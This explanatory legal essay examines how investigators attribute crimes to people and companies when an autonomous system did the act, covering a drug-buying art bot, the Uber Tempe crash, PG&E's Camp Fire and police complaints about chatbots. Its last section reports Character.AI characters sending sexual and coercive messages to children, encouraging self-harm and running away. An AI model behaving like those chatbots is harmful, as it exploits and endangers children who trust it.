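# Investigating crimes where the harmful conduct came from an autonomous AI system

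## What investigators must prove when a machine did the act

Most crimes consist of a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, and criminal law has generally assumed that one person supplies both. AI systems undermine that assumption because a chatbot can write a sexual message to a child, or an agent (a program that takes actions by itself over many steps) can break into a company's computers, without anyone having chosen the message or the target. Police and prosecutors still need a person or company to charge, so much of their work is tracing the machine's output back to people and finding out what those people wanted, knew or ignored at the time.

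A Swiss art project gave prosecutors an early and fairly harmless example. In autumn 2014 Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, wrote a program called the Random Darknet Shopper and gave it $100 in Bitcoin to spend each week. According to Next Nature (2015), the program picked one item at random from Agora, a market on the dark web (the part of the internet that users reach through software that hides their identity), and had it shipped to Switzerland. The deliveries included counterfeit jeans, baseball caps with a hidden camera, a scan of a passport and ten ecstasy pills. The pills were vacuum-sealed in foil inside a DVD case so that an X-ray would show a DVD. The artists announced that the pills had arrived and exhibited them with the other purchases at the Kunst Halle St. Gallen.

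The public prosecutor's office of St. Gallen seized and sealed the work on 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, according to Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping*. The office reportedly cited safety. CoinDesk noted that the artists called the seizure an unjustified intervention in the freedom of art, and for three months they expected a charge of drug possession. In April the prosecutors dropped the case and returned everything except the pills, which the authorities destroyed. Dazed reported that the pills had tested positive for MDMA.

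The artists published the prosecutor's reasons, and Vice quoted them. The prosecutor found that possessing the ecstasy had been "a reasonable means" of starting a public debate, and that the interest in the questions the work raised outweighed a small risk to third parties. Thomas Hansjakob, speaking for the St. Gallen authorities, gave Digital Trends more practical reasons. He said nobody could have taken the drugs from the display, and the group never meant to sell or consume them. Vice concluded that the decision left the legal question about robots untested. No court ruled on it, but by excusing possession because of its artistic purpose, the prosecutor accepted that somebody possessed the pills, and that purpose was the artists'. The program's part in the purchase was not one of the reasons for the excuse.

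### The elements of an offence

The conduct element is the act that the law forbids, such as buying, possessing, sending or touching something. "But we never possessed the drugs," Weisskopf told Vice, reasoning that possession usually means drugs in somebody's pockets. That argument is weak in most legal systems, because possession also covers control over a thing, and the pills lay in a display that the artists had set up. The purchase is a little harder to prove, because nobody clicked on anything. Still, a person who sets a trap acts when setting it, and the artists acted when they gave the program money and sent it to Agora. They said that they were responsible for what the bot did.

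The mental element is the state of mind that the offence requires. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template and many US states have drawn on, has four levels. A person acts with purpose when they aim for the result, and with knowledge when they are practically certain it will follow. Recklessness means seeing a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. Negligence means failing to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Swiss, German and Dutch lawyers also treat conduct as intentional when the person sees a result as possible and accepts it, which includes some conduct that an American court would call reckless.

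The artists' position on this scale changed over time. When they started the program, they were not aiming at drugs in particular. Vice counted twelve of the bot's thirteen purchases as legal, which is generous given the counterfeits and the passport scan, and thought it possible, "maybe even likely", that the bot would have stayed within the law. As a crude check, if each purchase had a one-in-thirteen chance of being drugs, in line with the bot's record, a run of thirteen would include drugs about two times in three. That is well short of practical certainty, so knowledge would be hard to prove, but it is far too high a chance for someone who sends a shopper into such a market to claim surprise. Once the parcel was open, knowledge was no longer hard to prove, because the artists knew exactly what they had and wrote about it on their blog. Investigators can often use this kind of later knowledge,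 where nobody may have known what a machine was about to do, but somebody learned what it had done and then let it continue or kept the proceeds.

For offences defined by a result, such as homicide, the prosecution must also prove causation. It must show that the result would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the link between the two is close enough to hold the defendant legally responsible. A free decision by another adult can break that link. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a man who prepared a syringe of heroin for another man had not caused his death, because the other man had freely injected himself. A chatbot company can make the same argument about a user who killed himself, or shot somebody else, after long conversations with its product. The argument is weaker if the user was a child or seriously ill.

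The last route to a conviction is accomplice liability, which applies to a person who helps or encourages someone else's crime with the mental state the law requires. Many legal systems require purpose, meaning that the helper must want the crime to succeed, while others accept knowledge of the crime. Someone who sells a kitchen knife without knowing that the buyer plans to stab his neighbour meets neither standard.

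### Who can be a defendant

In the Swiss case, Time's *A Drug-Buying Robot Has Been Freed From Police Custody* playfully described the program's release as if it were a prisoner's, but in law the program was an exhibit. Vice listed "the robot is responsible" as one of three possible outcomes, but added that someone would have to ban robots or put one on trial.

No present legal system convicts software, because criminal law punishes persons and software is not one. Many countries treat companies as persons for this purpose, but a company has money that a court can take and directors who can appear on its behalf. A program cannot own property, answer a summons or instruct a lawyer. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, mainly to compensate for damage, but by October 2020 it was stating that AI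 systems have no legal personality. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has argued since 2010 that a system which takes in facts and pursues a goal could satisfy the mental element of a crime in a functional sense. Even if a court agreed, it would have nobody to punish, and the authorities can switch off or impound a program without a conviction.

Investigators look at the people around the machine, and who those people are depends on how it works. A present-day chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and produces its answer piece by piece. Each choice involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. The answer also depends on the model's training, the hidden standing instructions written by the product's operator (the system prompt), and everything the user has typed so far. An agent runs the same kind of model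 in a loop. The model outputs a step to take, such as running a command or opening a website, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs the next step.

The user, who typed the request, is the obvious first suspect. On some services, another is the member of the public who wrote the name and personality of a custom chatbot character that strangers talk to. That person may have designed it for sexual conversation, or may have written a few lines and forgotten about it. The deployer and the developer are also possible suspects. The deployer is the company that offers the system in a product, writes the system prompt, sets the age checks and receives the complaints. The developer builds and trains the model, and may also be the deployer. Individual officers, meaning managers and engineers who knew of a danger and had the power to act on it, can be suspects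 too. Prosecutors must prove what an officer personally did or failed to do and that officer's own state of mind, while for a company they must rely on corporate attribution, the legal rule for whose acts and thoughts count as the company's.

### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with crimes in which one party does the act and another has the guilty mind. In 1840 an English court convicted Catherine Michael of murdering her baby. She had given the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium tincture, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. Neither the nurse nor the boy had committed a crime. The law treated the killing as Michael's own, although it did not happen as she planned.

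A person who uses a blameless go-between to commit a crime commits it personally. Lawyers call the go-between an "innocent agent", where "agent" does not mean an AI agent. Similarly, under American federal law, whoever wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is punishable as if he had done it. The German criminal code also covers a person who commits an offence "through another". A computer program is not another person, so it may be more natural to call it a tool, like a timer on a bomb. A user who instructs an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers still commits the break-in personally.

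The innocent agent rule worked against Michael because she wanted the baby dead. It attributes the act to the person with the guilty mind, so it does not apply when there is no such person. Suppose a business offers a companion chatbot, and the chatbot urges a lonely teenager to kill himself. The words and the harm are both real, but the user did not ask for the encouragement, the deployer did not want it, and the developer had perhaps trained the model to avoid it. The gap between the act and any human intent may be wider still with AI agents. *Welcome to the Age of AI Crime and Punishment* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes a feature by the journalist Evan Ratliff on systems that are gaining the ability to commit crimes "absent specific human instruction — and, perhaps, in defiance of it".

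Accomplice liability does not close this gap. It requires someone else to commit a crime, and software does not commit crimes, so the company that runs a chatbot cannot be the chatbot's accomplice. The company could be an accomplice to a human user's crime, but prosecutors would then have to prove the required purpose or knowledge within the company. Otherwise they can charge only offences of recklessness or negligence. Most legal systems have such offences for deaths and serious injuries, but they are much rarer for threats, sexual messages and computer break-ins, because legislatures wrote those laws with a deliberate human sender or intruder in mind.

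### A threat that nobody wrote

In February 2015, Dutch police questioned Jeffry van der Goot, a 28-year-old software developer in Amsterdam, because an account belonging to him had posted "I seriously want to kill people" with reference to an upcoming event in the city. Sophos' *Robot tweets “I seriously want to kill people”, prompts police response* reports that the officers learned a bot had written the post by joining random chunks of his old tweets into new sentences. The bot had been answering another bot at the time, according to Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police*. Van der Goot had not written the program. Its author, who lived in France, apologised to him and reported feeling scared.

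In an earlier Dutch case, a man announced on Twitter in August 2011 that he would soon buy an AK-47 and open fire on the Grote Markt, a town square, and tagged the Zeeland police so that they received the message directly. According to *Threats via Twitter* (2013), an English version of the judgment, the court convicted him because he had knowingly accepted the chance of causing fear. He had written the message himself and could read it before sending it, whereas Van der Goot did not write the threat his machine posted and could not read it beforehand. At most, Van der Goot had accepted that a machine would publish scraps of his own tweets in a new order, and few people would expect that to produce a death threat.

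Van der Goot deleted the bot at the request of the police. Tech Monitor quotes him as saying that he had to explain Twitter bots to the officers, that he could not blame them for taking the message seriously, and that "apparently" he was responsible. Techdirt's *Twitter Bot 'Issues' Death Threat, Police Investigate* predicted that intent would be the first requirement dropped once algorithms began committing crimes by accident. The case hardly supports that prediction, since van der Goot lost only the bot. The request still mattered, because if he had left the bot running after the visit, he could no longer have said that he did not know what it might post.

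### Cologne and the question of steering

Investigators must first establish whether a person was controlling the machine, and a recent German case depends on the answer. On the night of 10 to 11 October 2026, a red and gold humanoid robot, 1.2 metres tall, approached a 16-year-old girl from behind as she stood with two friends outside a fast-food restaurant in Cologne. Police say that it touched her buttocks and made thrusting movements toward her. They found the robot in the boot of a car and confiscated it, along with the mobile phones of its suspected owner, aged 16, and a 19-year-old companion. The two allegedly filmed the scene, streamed it live and provided the commentary. A police spokesman, who called the case "new territory for us", said that both were suspects and that neither had been charged as of 13 October, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old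 girl* (2026), an Associated Press report.

That report's opening sentence says the two young men were controlling the robot, but the police had not said this. *Roboter soll 16-Jährige begrapscht haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster RTL, says that detectives were examining whether somebody had steered it remotely, and that the spokesman also mentioned the possibility of movements programmed in advance. Knauth's *Ermittlungen in Köln* (2026), which draws on the German news agency dpa, gives the suspected offence as insult of a sexual nature and reports the police view that steering could be decisive. It also explains that the answer is not obvious because the manufacturer advertises the robot as acting independently, but an owner can teach it movements by demonstrating them.

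If one of the two streamers was steering the robot live, it was a tool and he did the touching. If it was running a routine that one of them had taught it, a person is still behind the gestures, and investigators must establish what he expected when he let it loose in a crowd. The remaining possibility is that the robot was moving on its own and bumped into the woman. One of the streamers claims in a TikTok clip that it was dodging a man and ran into her by accident. Longer videos show it making sexual movements after the collision. That does not disprove an accident, but it is difficult to see where a robot would get such movements unless somebody had taught or installed them. In other footage, one of the men repeatedly shouts at the robot and pulls it back while bystanders laugh, which could be a genuine attempt to stop it or part of the performance.

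CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026) reported that investigators were still trying on 14 October to establish whether anyone had deliberately controlled the robot. The seized phones may help if one of them sent the robot commands and recorded when. The live stream may help too, because commentary that announced a movement before the robot made it would be strong evidence of control. German law punishes insult only when it is intentional, though accepting the possibility of insulting someone is enough. If the touching was a real accident, it would therefore not be a punishable insult, but investigators would still have to explain the gestures.

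## When a company can be charged: Uber's fatal crash and other precedents

The Cologne police had to find out whether anyone was steering the robot. When an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, nobody disputed that software was driving or that Uber had built the software and sent the car out, but prosecutors charged only the woman in the driver's seat.

Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk, when a converted Volvo hit her at 39 mph. Uber's self-driving division was testing the car on a fixed route, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in detail in *Collision Between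 Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, about 350 feet ahead. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. With each new label it discarded the record of where she had been, so for most of that time it treated her as standing still or as moving along the next lane. Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The software did not place Herzberg fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

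The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car sounded no alert when it began. Even afterwards the software did not brake hard, because Uber had reserved maximum braking for collisions that the car could avoid. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown only 0.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, braking hard as soon as the software recognised the danger would have cut the speed at impact to around 20 mph.

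The Volvo had also come from the factory with its own emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever the software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road, and the factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had solved the radar problem and left Volvo's braking on.

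That left Vasquez as the only safeguard. A camera inside the car showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The street was lit, and the NTSB concluded that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

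Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the video unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators on video breaking the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

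The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works), all of which the agency traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault and its findings did not bind prosecutors, but the criminal case also focused on Vasquez rather than Uber.

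### One person charged

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In March, eight months before the final accident report, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. Polk also recommended an expert analysis of the crash video, which probably did not show accurately what a person in the driver's seat could have seen.

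In September 2020 Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Her lawyers maintained that she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone, on the passenger seat. That is hard to reconcile with her earlier statement to accident investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat, her own was in her purse, and she had been attending to the car's tablet. If her lawyers were right, Uber would have been further implicated, because the distraction would have been part of her job.

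Polk gave no explanation, so her reasons can only be inferred, but the case against Vasquez was simpler than a case against Uber would have been. Vasquez alone supplied both the conduct element, failing to watch the road, and the mental element, and a camera had filmed her. Uber's failures were spread among different people. Engineers designed the one-second pause and disabled the Volvo's braking, managers removed the second operator, and supervisors did not review the video. Each choice had a reason that sounds tolerable by itself, and the accident findings do not identify any one employee as negligent enough for a homicide charge.

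Uber could also have argued that Vasquez's inattention broke the chain of causation. That argument would have been weak, since the company had put her there as its main safeguard and had already caught 18 operators doing much the same. An article in the Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when an autonomous car becomes dangerous. That concern is a good one for the last second before the crash but less persuasive for the five seconds before that, when Vasquez could have seen Herzberg without any warning from the car.

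### Whose acts count in American law

The broadest rule in common use for attributing crimes to companies comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). A jury had convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager over illegal rebates on sugar shipments. Civil law already made companies pay for harm that their employees did at work, even against express orders, and the Court held that Congress could apply the same principle to crime. Federal courts now attribute to a company any crime that an employee, however junior, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

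In Tempe that rule would have given prosecutors much of a case against Uber. Vasquez was driving a company car on a company route, and she has since admitted a crime. The phone ban would not have been a defence. Uber could have argued that watching television benefited only Vasquez, but prosecutors would have answered that her crime was in how she did the driving Uber had hired her to do.

But this is a rule for federal crimes, and a death on a city street is normally a matter for state law. Arizona's criminal code is narrower, and for most felonies prosecutors must show that a director or senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct, or that the company failed in a specific legal duty. To show tolerance, prosecutors would have needed a senior manager who knew that operators were looking at their phones and let it continue. The 18 known violations help to show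 knowledge, but the company sacked nine people and retrained nine, which looks more like enforcement than tolerance. Arizona also placed almost no specific duties on companies that tested with a person in the car. These obstacles may well explain Polk's conclusion.

A later federal case made the mental element easier to prove against large organisations. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum. The law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The First Circuit approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, so it did not matter if one knew about the withdrawals and another knew about the reporting rule. This pooled knowledge did not prove that the bank had broken the law wilfully, so prosecutors also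 relied on evidence that it had been indifferent to its duty.

Different Uber employees knew about different risks. The software's designers knew that it did not account for people crossing in the middle of a block, and trainers prepared operators to watch for them. Engineers knew about the pause and the disabled brakes. Managers knew that some operators broke the phone rule, and they had removed the second operator from the cars. A person who knew all of this and still sent cars out at night at 45 mph might fairly be called reckless, but the accident investigators did not establish that such a person existed. Critics object to pooling employees' knowledge because it can give a company a guilty mind that no person in it had. American courts have been reluctant to extend pooling from knowledge to intent.

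### Directing minds, senior managers and corporate culture

English courts long applied a much narrower rule than the American one. In *Tesco v Nattrass*, in 1971, the House of Lords cleared a supermarket chain whose branch had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf. The branch manager had failed to check, but the judges held that he, as one of several hundred managers, did not count as the company. For a crime with a mental element, only the company's "directing mind and will" counted, which in practice meant the board and the few people who exercised its powers. The rule favoured big companies, whose directors are rarely involved in daily operations. It would have protected Uber unless somebody at the very top had personally been grossly negligent about the Tempe tests.

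Parliament has since widened the rule twice. According to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act attributed a senior manager's economic crimes to the company from 26 December 2023, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to all offences. The extension has been in force since 29 June 2026 and includes no defence for companies that had good compliance systems, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines a senior manager, regardless of job title, as someone who plays a significant role in decisions about how a substantial part of the organisation runs, or who actually manages it. The manager must have acted within actual or apparent authority, but Mondaq notes that prosecutors need not show that the company authorised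 the conduct or knew of it.

The head of Uber's self-driving division would surely qualify, and perhaps the manager of the Tempe site, which had 40 test cars and 254 operators. Prosecutors would still have to prove that one such manager personally committed an offence such as gross negligence manslaughter. Knowledge spread across several departments would not be enough.

Britain has had a separate offence of corporate manslaughter since 2008. A company commits it if it causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and the way its senior management organised the work was a substantial part of that breach. No individual manager needs to be guilty. This offence fits the Tempe crash better than the senior manager rule does, because removing the second operator, leaving video unwatched and working without a safety plan are all failures of organisation. It covers only deaths, so it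 would not apply to a machine that threatens somebody, grooms a child or breaks into a computer.

France takes a middle course. Article 121-2 of its penal code makes a company liable for offences that its organs or representatives commit on its behalf, and since the end of 2005 this has applied to nearly every kind of offence. A site manager to whom the directors have delegated authority can count as a representative, but an ordinary driver cannot. Prosecutors generally have to identify the organ or representative, but the threshold for accidental deaths is lower for companies than for individuals. An individual who caused a death only indirectly must have committed a serious fault, whereas ordinary negligence by a representative is enough to convict the company. If Herzberg had died in France, Uber might have been convicted if a site manager with delegated authority over safety had left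 the operators' video unwatched.

Australia's federal Criminal Code treats the physical and mental elements of an offence separately. The acts of any employee within the scope of the job count as the company's. For the mental element, prosecutors can prove that the board or a senior manager authorised or permitted the offence, that a "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated it, or that the company lacked a culture that required compliance with the law. For negligence, they can add together the conduct of many employees and rely on poor supervision. The negligence provision suits the Uber facts better than the corporate culture provisions. Accident investigators criticised Uber's safety culture, but a company can be careless about safety without tolerating crime, and the nine dismissals would help Uber again. However, the code governs federal offences, and a fatal crash in an Australian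 city would usually fall under state law.

### Pacific Gas and Electric

On 8 November 2018 a worn hook on a transmission tower in northern California broke, and the power line it held up started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020 the chief executive of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that owned the line, pleaded guilty on the company's behalf in a Butte County court to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire, according to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*.

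The fire charge required recklessness, and prosecutors relied largely on the company's own documents to show it. *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request for Safety Certification* (Long, 2020) reproduces the District Attorney's account of these documents. In 1987 a PG&E crew found grooves in the hooks on another part of the same original line, and the company's laboratory photographed them. In 2010 outside consultants recommended regular climbing inspections and tests of the oldest towers. PG&E did not adopt the recommendations because, a senior director later said, the consultants' failure data were unreliable. Another crew photographed similar wear in 2011. In June 2018, five months before the fire, the laboratory estimated that plates holding such hooks on another line would last 97 to 100 years, and the hook that broke was at least 97 years old.

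KQED reported that in 2007 an engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of the line that later failed, and described failure as imminent because of the age of the towers and cables. PG&E set aside $200,000 and dropped the work in 2009. After five towers on the line fell in December 2012, an engineer recommended inspecting the remaining ones, but the company did not do so. The television station ABC10 reported that the people who patrolled the lines told the grand jury nobody had trained them to look for worn hooks.

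Prosecutors considered charging individuals and decided they could not. A California officer is criminally liable only for what he personally took part in or knew about, and many of the decisions dated from the 1980s and 1990s. One division maintained the towers and another maintained the cables, and each assumed the hooks were the other's job. In the account that Long reproduces, the District Attorney nevertheless held "the corporation as an entity" responsible for the knowledge. This comes close to pooling, and because PG&E pleaded guilty, no trial court had to decide whether it was correct. The company also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the evidence, since it was trying to get out of bankruptcy by the end of that month.

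Uber had warnings too, but the phone violations went back less than a year and the company had acted on each one that it found. PG&E had 31 years of written warnings about one kind of worn part, several of them from its own laboratory and engineers. A state law in force since January 2017 also required it to run its lines so as to minimise the risk of catastrophic wildfire, a specific legal duty of the kind that was missing in Arizona. It was on probation for crimes connected with a gas explosion that had killed eight people in 2010. PG&E also had no individual operator to blame, as Uber had with Vasquez, because nobody had the job of stopping the cable from falling once the part failed. An investigator building a similar case against an AI company should look for earlier complaints and test results about the same failure, and for the names of the people who received them.

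### When no employee did the act

All these attribution rules require something that a person did or knew, whether an employee's crime, a senior manager's crime, a representative's negligence, or the combined knowledge of several people. Uber's software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but this could not count as Uber's knowledge because no employee had that information. If Vasquez had not been in the car, it would have been harder to hold Uber liable under the American federal rule. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over a chatbot's advice to a gunman faces the same difficulty.

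Failure-to-prevent offences avoid part of the attribution problem. The crime is the company's own failure, so prosecutors do not have to attribute anyone's act or state of mind to the company. Britain introduced the first such offence in the Bribery Act 2010. If an employee, agent or subsidiary pays a bribe for a company's benefit, the company commits an offence unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament extended the approach to the facilitation of tax evasion in 2017 and, for large organisations, to fraud from September 2025. British health and safety law similarly requires an employer to protect the public from the risks of its work as far as is reasonably practicable, and to prove that it did. Under such a rule, Uber would have had to justify the missing safety plan, the disabled brakes and the single operator, and prosecutors would not have had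 to find someone who knew about all three.

The existing failure-to-prevent offences do not cover a machine that acts by itself, because someone associated with the company must have committed the underlying crime. A legislature could close the gap by punishing a company that lacked reasonable safeguards when its system did something that would be a crime if a person did it. (Some proposals would instead treat AI agents as employees, which would make the 1909 rule relevant again.) Such an offence would be easiest to draft for deaths, where the harm is plain. Grooming is harder because the law usually defines it by the adult's sexual purpose, so a legislature would have to describe the forbidden messages without referring to purpose.

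### The case against broad corporate liability

Some scholars think the law went wrong in 1909. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, argues that convicting companies for their employees' crimes contradicts the ethical values behind Anglo-American criminal law, and wants to abandon corporate criminal liability altogether. A common objection is that a company cannot go to prison, so it is fined instead, and the money comes from shareholders who mostly knew nothing, or indirectly from staff and customers. PG&E's fine for the Camp Fire was about $3.5 million, while its settlements over that and other fires came to $25.5 billion, so the conviction added almost nothing to the financial cost. However, its shareholders had profited from the maintenance that the company did not do. The prosecution also brought its chief executive to court to plead guilty on the company's behalf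 while a judge read out the names of the dead, which a civil settlement would not have done.

The worry about disclosure is more serious, at least in practice. The legal economist Jennifer Arlen argued in 1994 that holding a company liable for every employee's crime can discourage it from looking for wrongdoing, because whatever it finds makes a conviction more likely. Both cases support her argument to some extent. Uber's 18 phone violations are on record because managers had watched some of the video, and the laboratory's reports helped to convict PG&E. Prosecutors would have had less evidence against a company that had never looked. The Butte County prosecutors partly addressed this problem by treating PG&E's failure to inspect as reckless in itself, but they could do so only because earlier warnings had given the company a reason to inspect.

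A defence of reasonable procedures is a better answer, because a company can then use the records of its checks to defend itself. Britain's new senior manager rule does not include one. If a developer tests its model carefully and records the results, but a senior manager then commits an offence by releasing the model anyway, the testing gives the company no defence, and investigators will ask for the test results first.

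## Sexual messages from a chatbot to a child: reports to police about Character.AI

Prosecutors could use PG&E's files because they had opened a criminal case. But the best-known complaints to police about chatbots sending sexual messages to children ended in the first conversations between a parent and an officer, because no person had written the messages.

The fullest account is The Washington Post's December 2025 article *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn’t know why*. It is about Character.AI, an app where roughly 20 million people a month message AI-generated characters, many of them written by other users. The newspaper identifies the child only as R and her mother as H.

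### An 11-year-old and "Mafia Husband"

R got an iPhone for her eleventh birthday and began talking to characters on Character.AI in June 2024, with openings like "What's up? I'm bored." Over the summer she withdrew from her family. In August her mother, H, found that R had TikTok and Snapchat, which she was not allowed to have, and deleted both. R sobbed and asked whether H had looked at Character.AI too, but H had never heard of it. Over the next month R often cried at night and had panic attacks. H searched the phone again, found emails from the company with subject lines such as "Jump back in", and opened one.

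It led her to dozens of conversations. A character called Mafia Husband had brought up sex, and when R wrote that she did not want it, the character replied "I don't care what you want" and told her she had no choice. Other characters described assaults on her. R had told one of them that she had tried to kill herself, and had acted out a suicide with another. The app had placed a notice under some graphic replies that read "Sometimes the AI generates a reply that doesn't meet our guidelines". H thought an adult predator had written the characters' messages under several screen names.

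H went to her local police department, which put her in touch with the Internet Crimes Against Children task force, part of a national network of police units that investigate the sexual exploitation of children online. A couple of days later, a cybercrime detective told her by phone that a chatbot had written the messages. "They told me the law has not caught up to this," she said. By her account, the officers wanted to act but could not, because there was no real person at the other end.

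The newspaper saw screenshots of the chats, but the detective's reasoning comes only from H. Kevin Roughton, who commands North Carolina's task force, described the same obstacle to the Post. He said that the laws on child exploitation are "designed to deal with situations that involve an identifiable human offender", and that investigators have very limited options when an AI system acts without direct human control.

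Nothing in the Post's account suggests that anyone tried to find out who had written Mafia Husband or asked the company what it knew. That is understandable for September 2024, when no family had yet sued Character.AI over a child's death and a detective had little reason to suspect the company. But it means the police answered only the easiest question, which was whether they could charge the chatbot.

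### Two British families

More than six years earlier, in January 2018, a mother in Gravesend, Kent, found suggestive messages to her seven-year-old daughter on the girl's iPad, including a dare to do "something naughty". They came from Cleverbot, a web program that builds its replies from earlier conversations with its users. Police gave her much the same answer, that no crime had taken place and there was no human to charge. Protothema's *Girl, 7, “groomed” online by Robot in UK!* took the story from the Russian outlet RT, which drew on the Daily Mirror, so the officers' exact words are uncertain.

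Cleverbot reuses what people type to it, so a human had quite possibly typed those words, or something like them, in an earlier chat. But that person was writing to a program, not a child, and could not have known where the words would appear next.

The second British case lasted much longer. The BBC's *'A predator in your home'* reports that an autistic 13-year-old who was being bullied at school turned to Character.AI for friendship, and that his mother says a chatbot groomed him from October 2023 to June 2024. Grooming means building a child's trust to abuse them sexually. Early messages expressed sympathy about the bullying and thanked him for "letting me in". Later ones declared love and criticised his parents for restricting him. The chatbot then sent messages about touching his body, encouraged him to run away, and talked of being together in the afterlife. His mother had checked his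 computer several times and seen nothing. His older brother discovered that the boy was using a VPN, software that disguises a user's connection, to reach the app.

The BBC does not report any complaint to the police in this case. Laura Kyrke-Smith, the MP for Aylesbury, gave a very similar account in June 2025, when she told the Commons that a Character.AI chatbot had groomed a constituent's 12-year-old son, according to Hansard's *Business of the House Debate* (2025). In May 2026 she added that the chatbot had turned the boy against his school and parents and made sexual advances, according to Bucks Radio. Nobody has said whether this is the same family.

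### The messages against the text of the offences

Detectives who investigate grooming often pose as children online. If an adult sends sexual messages to an officer posing as a 13-year-old, a court can convict the adult of an attempt even though no child was involved, because the crime depends on what the adult believed and wanted. When a chatbot sends sexual messages to a real child, there is no adult sender whose beliefs a court could examine.

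The main American federal offence is enticement, under 18 U.S.C. § 2422(b). It applies to anyone who uses the mail, the internet or another means of interstate commerce and "knowingly persuades, induces, entices, or coerces" someone under 18 to engage in prostitution or in sexual activity "for which any person can be charged" with a crime. The section also covers attempts, and the sentence is ten years to life in prison.

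Some of this language fits R's messages well, since "coerces" fairly describes telling a child that she has no choice. But "whoever", which in federal statutes covers companies as well as people, does not cover software, and "knowingly" requires a mind that knows something. The messages that the Post quotes also describe sexual acts inside a story, and none includes a request that R do anything outside it. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether "sexual activity" has to involve physical contact with another person, but on any reading the sender must urge the child towards some real conduct. An adult stranger who had typed the same words might therefore escape an enticement charge too. Prosecutors would more likely charge such a stranger with sending obscene material to a child under 16, a separate federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years.

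The English offence in section 15A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 fits much better, because Parliament wrote it for messages. It came into force in April 2017, nine months before the Gravesend complaint. A person aged 18 or over commits the offence if, "for the purpose of obtaining sexual gratification", they intentionally communicate with a child under 16, the communication is sexual, and they do not reasonably believe that the child is 16 or older. The maximum sentence is two years.

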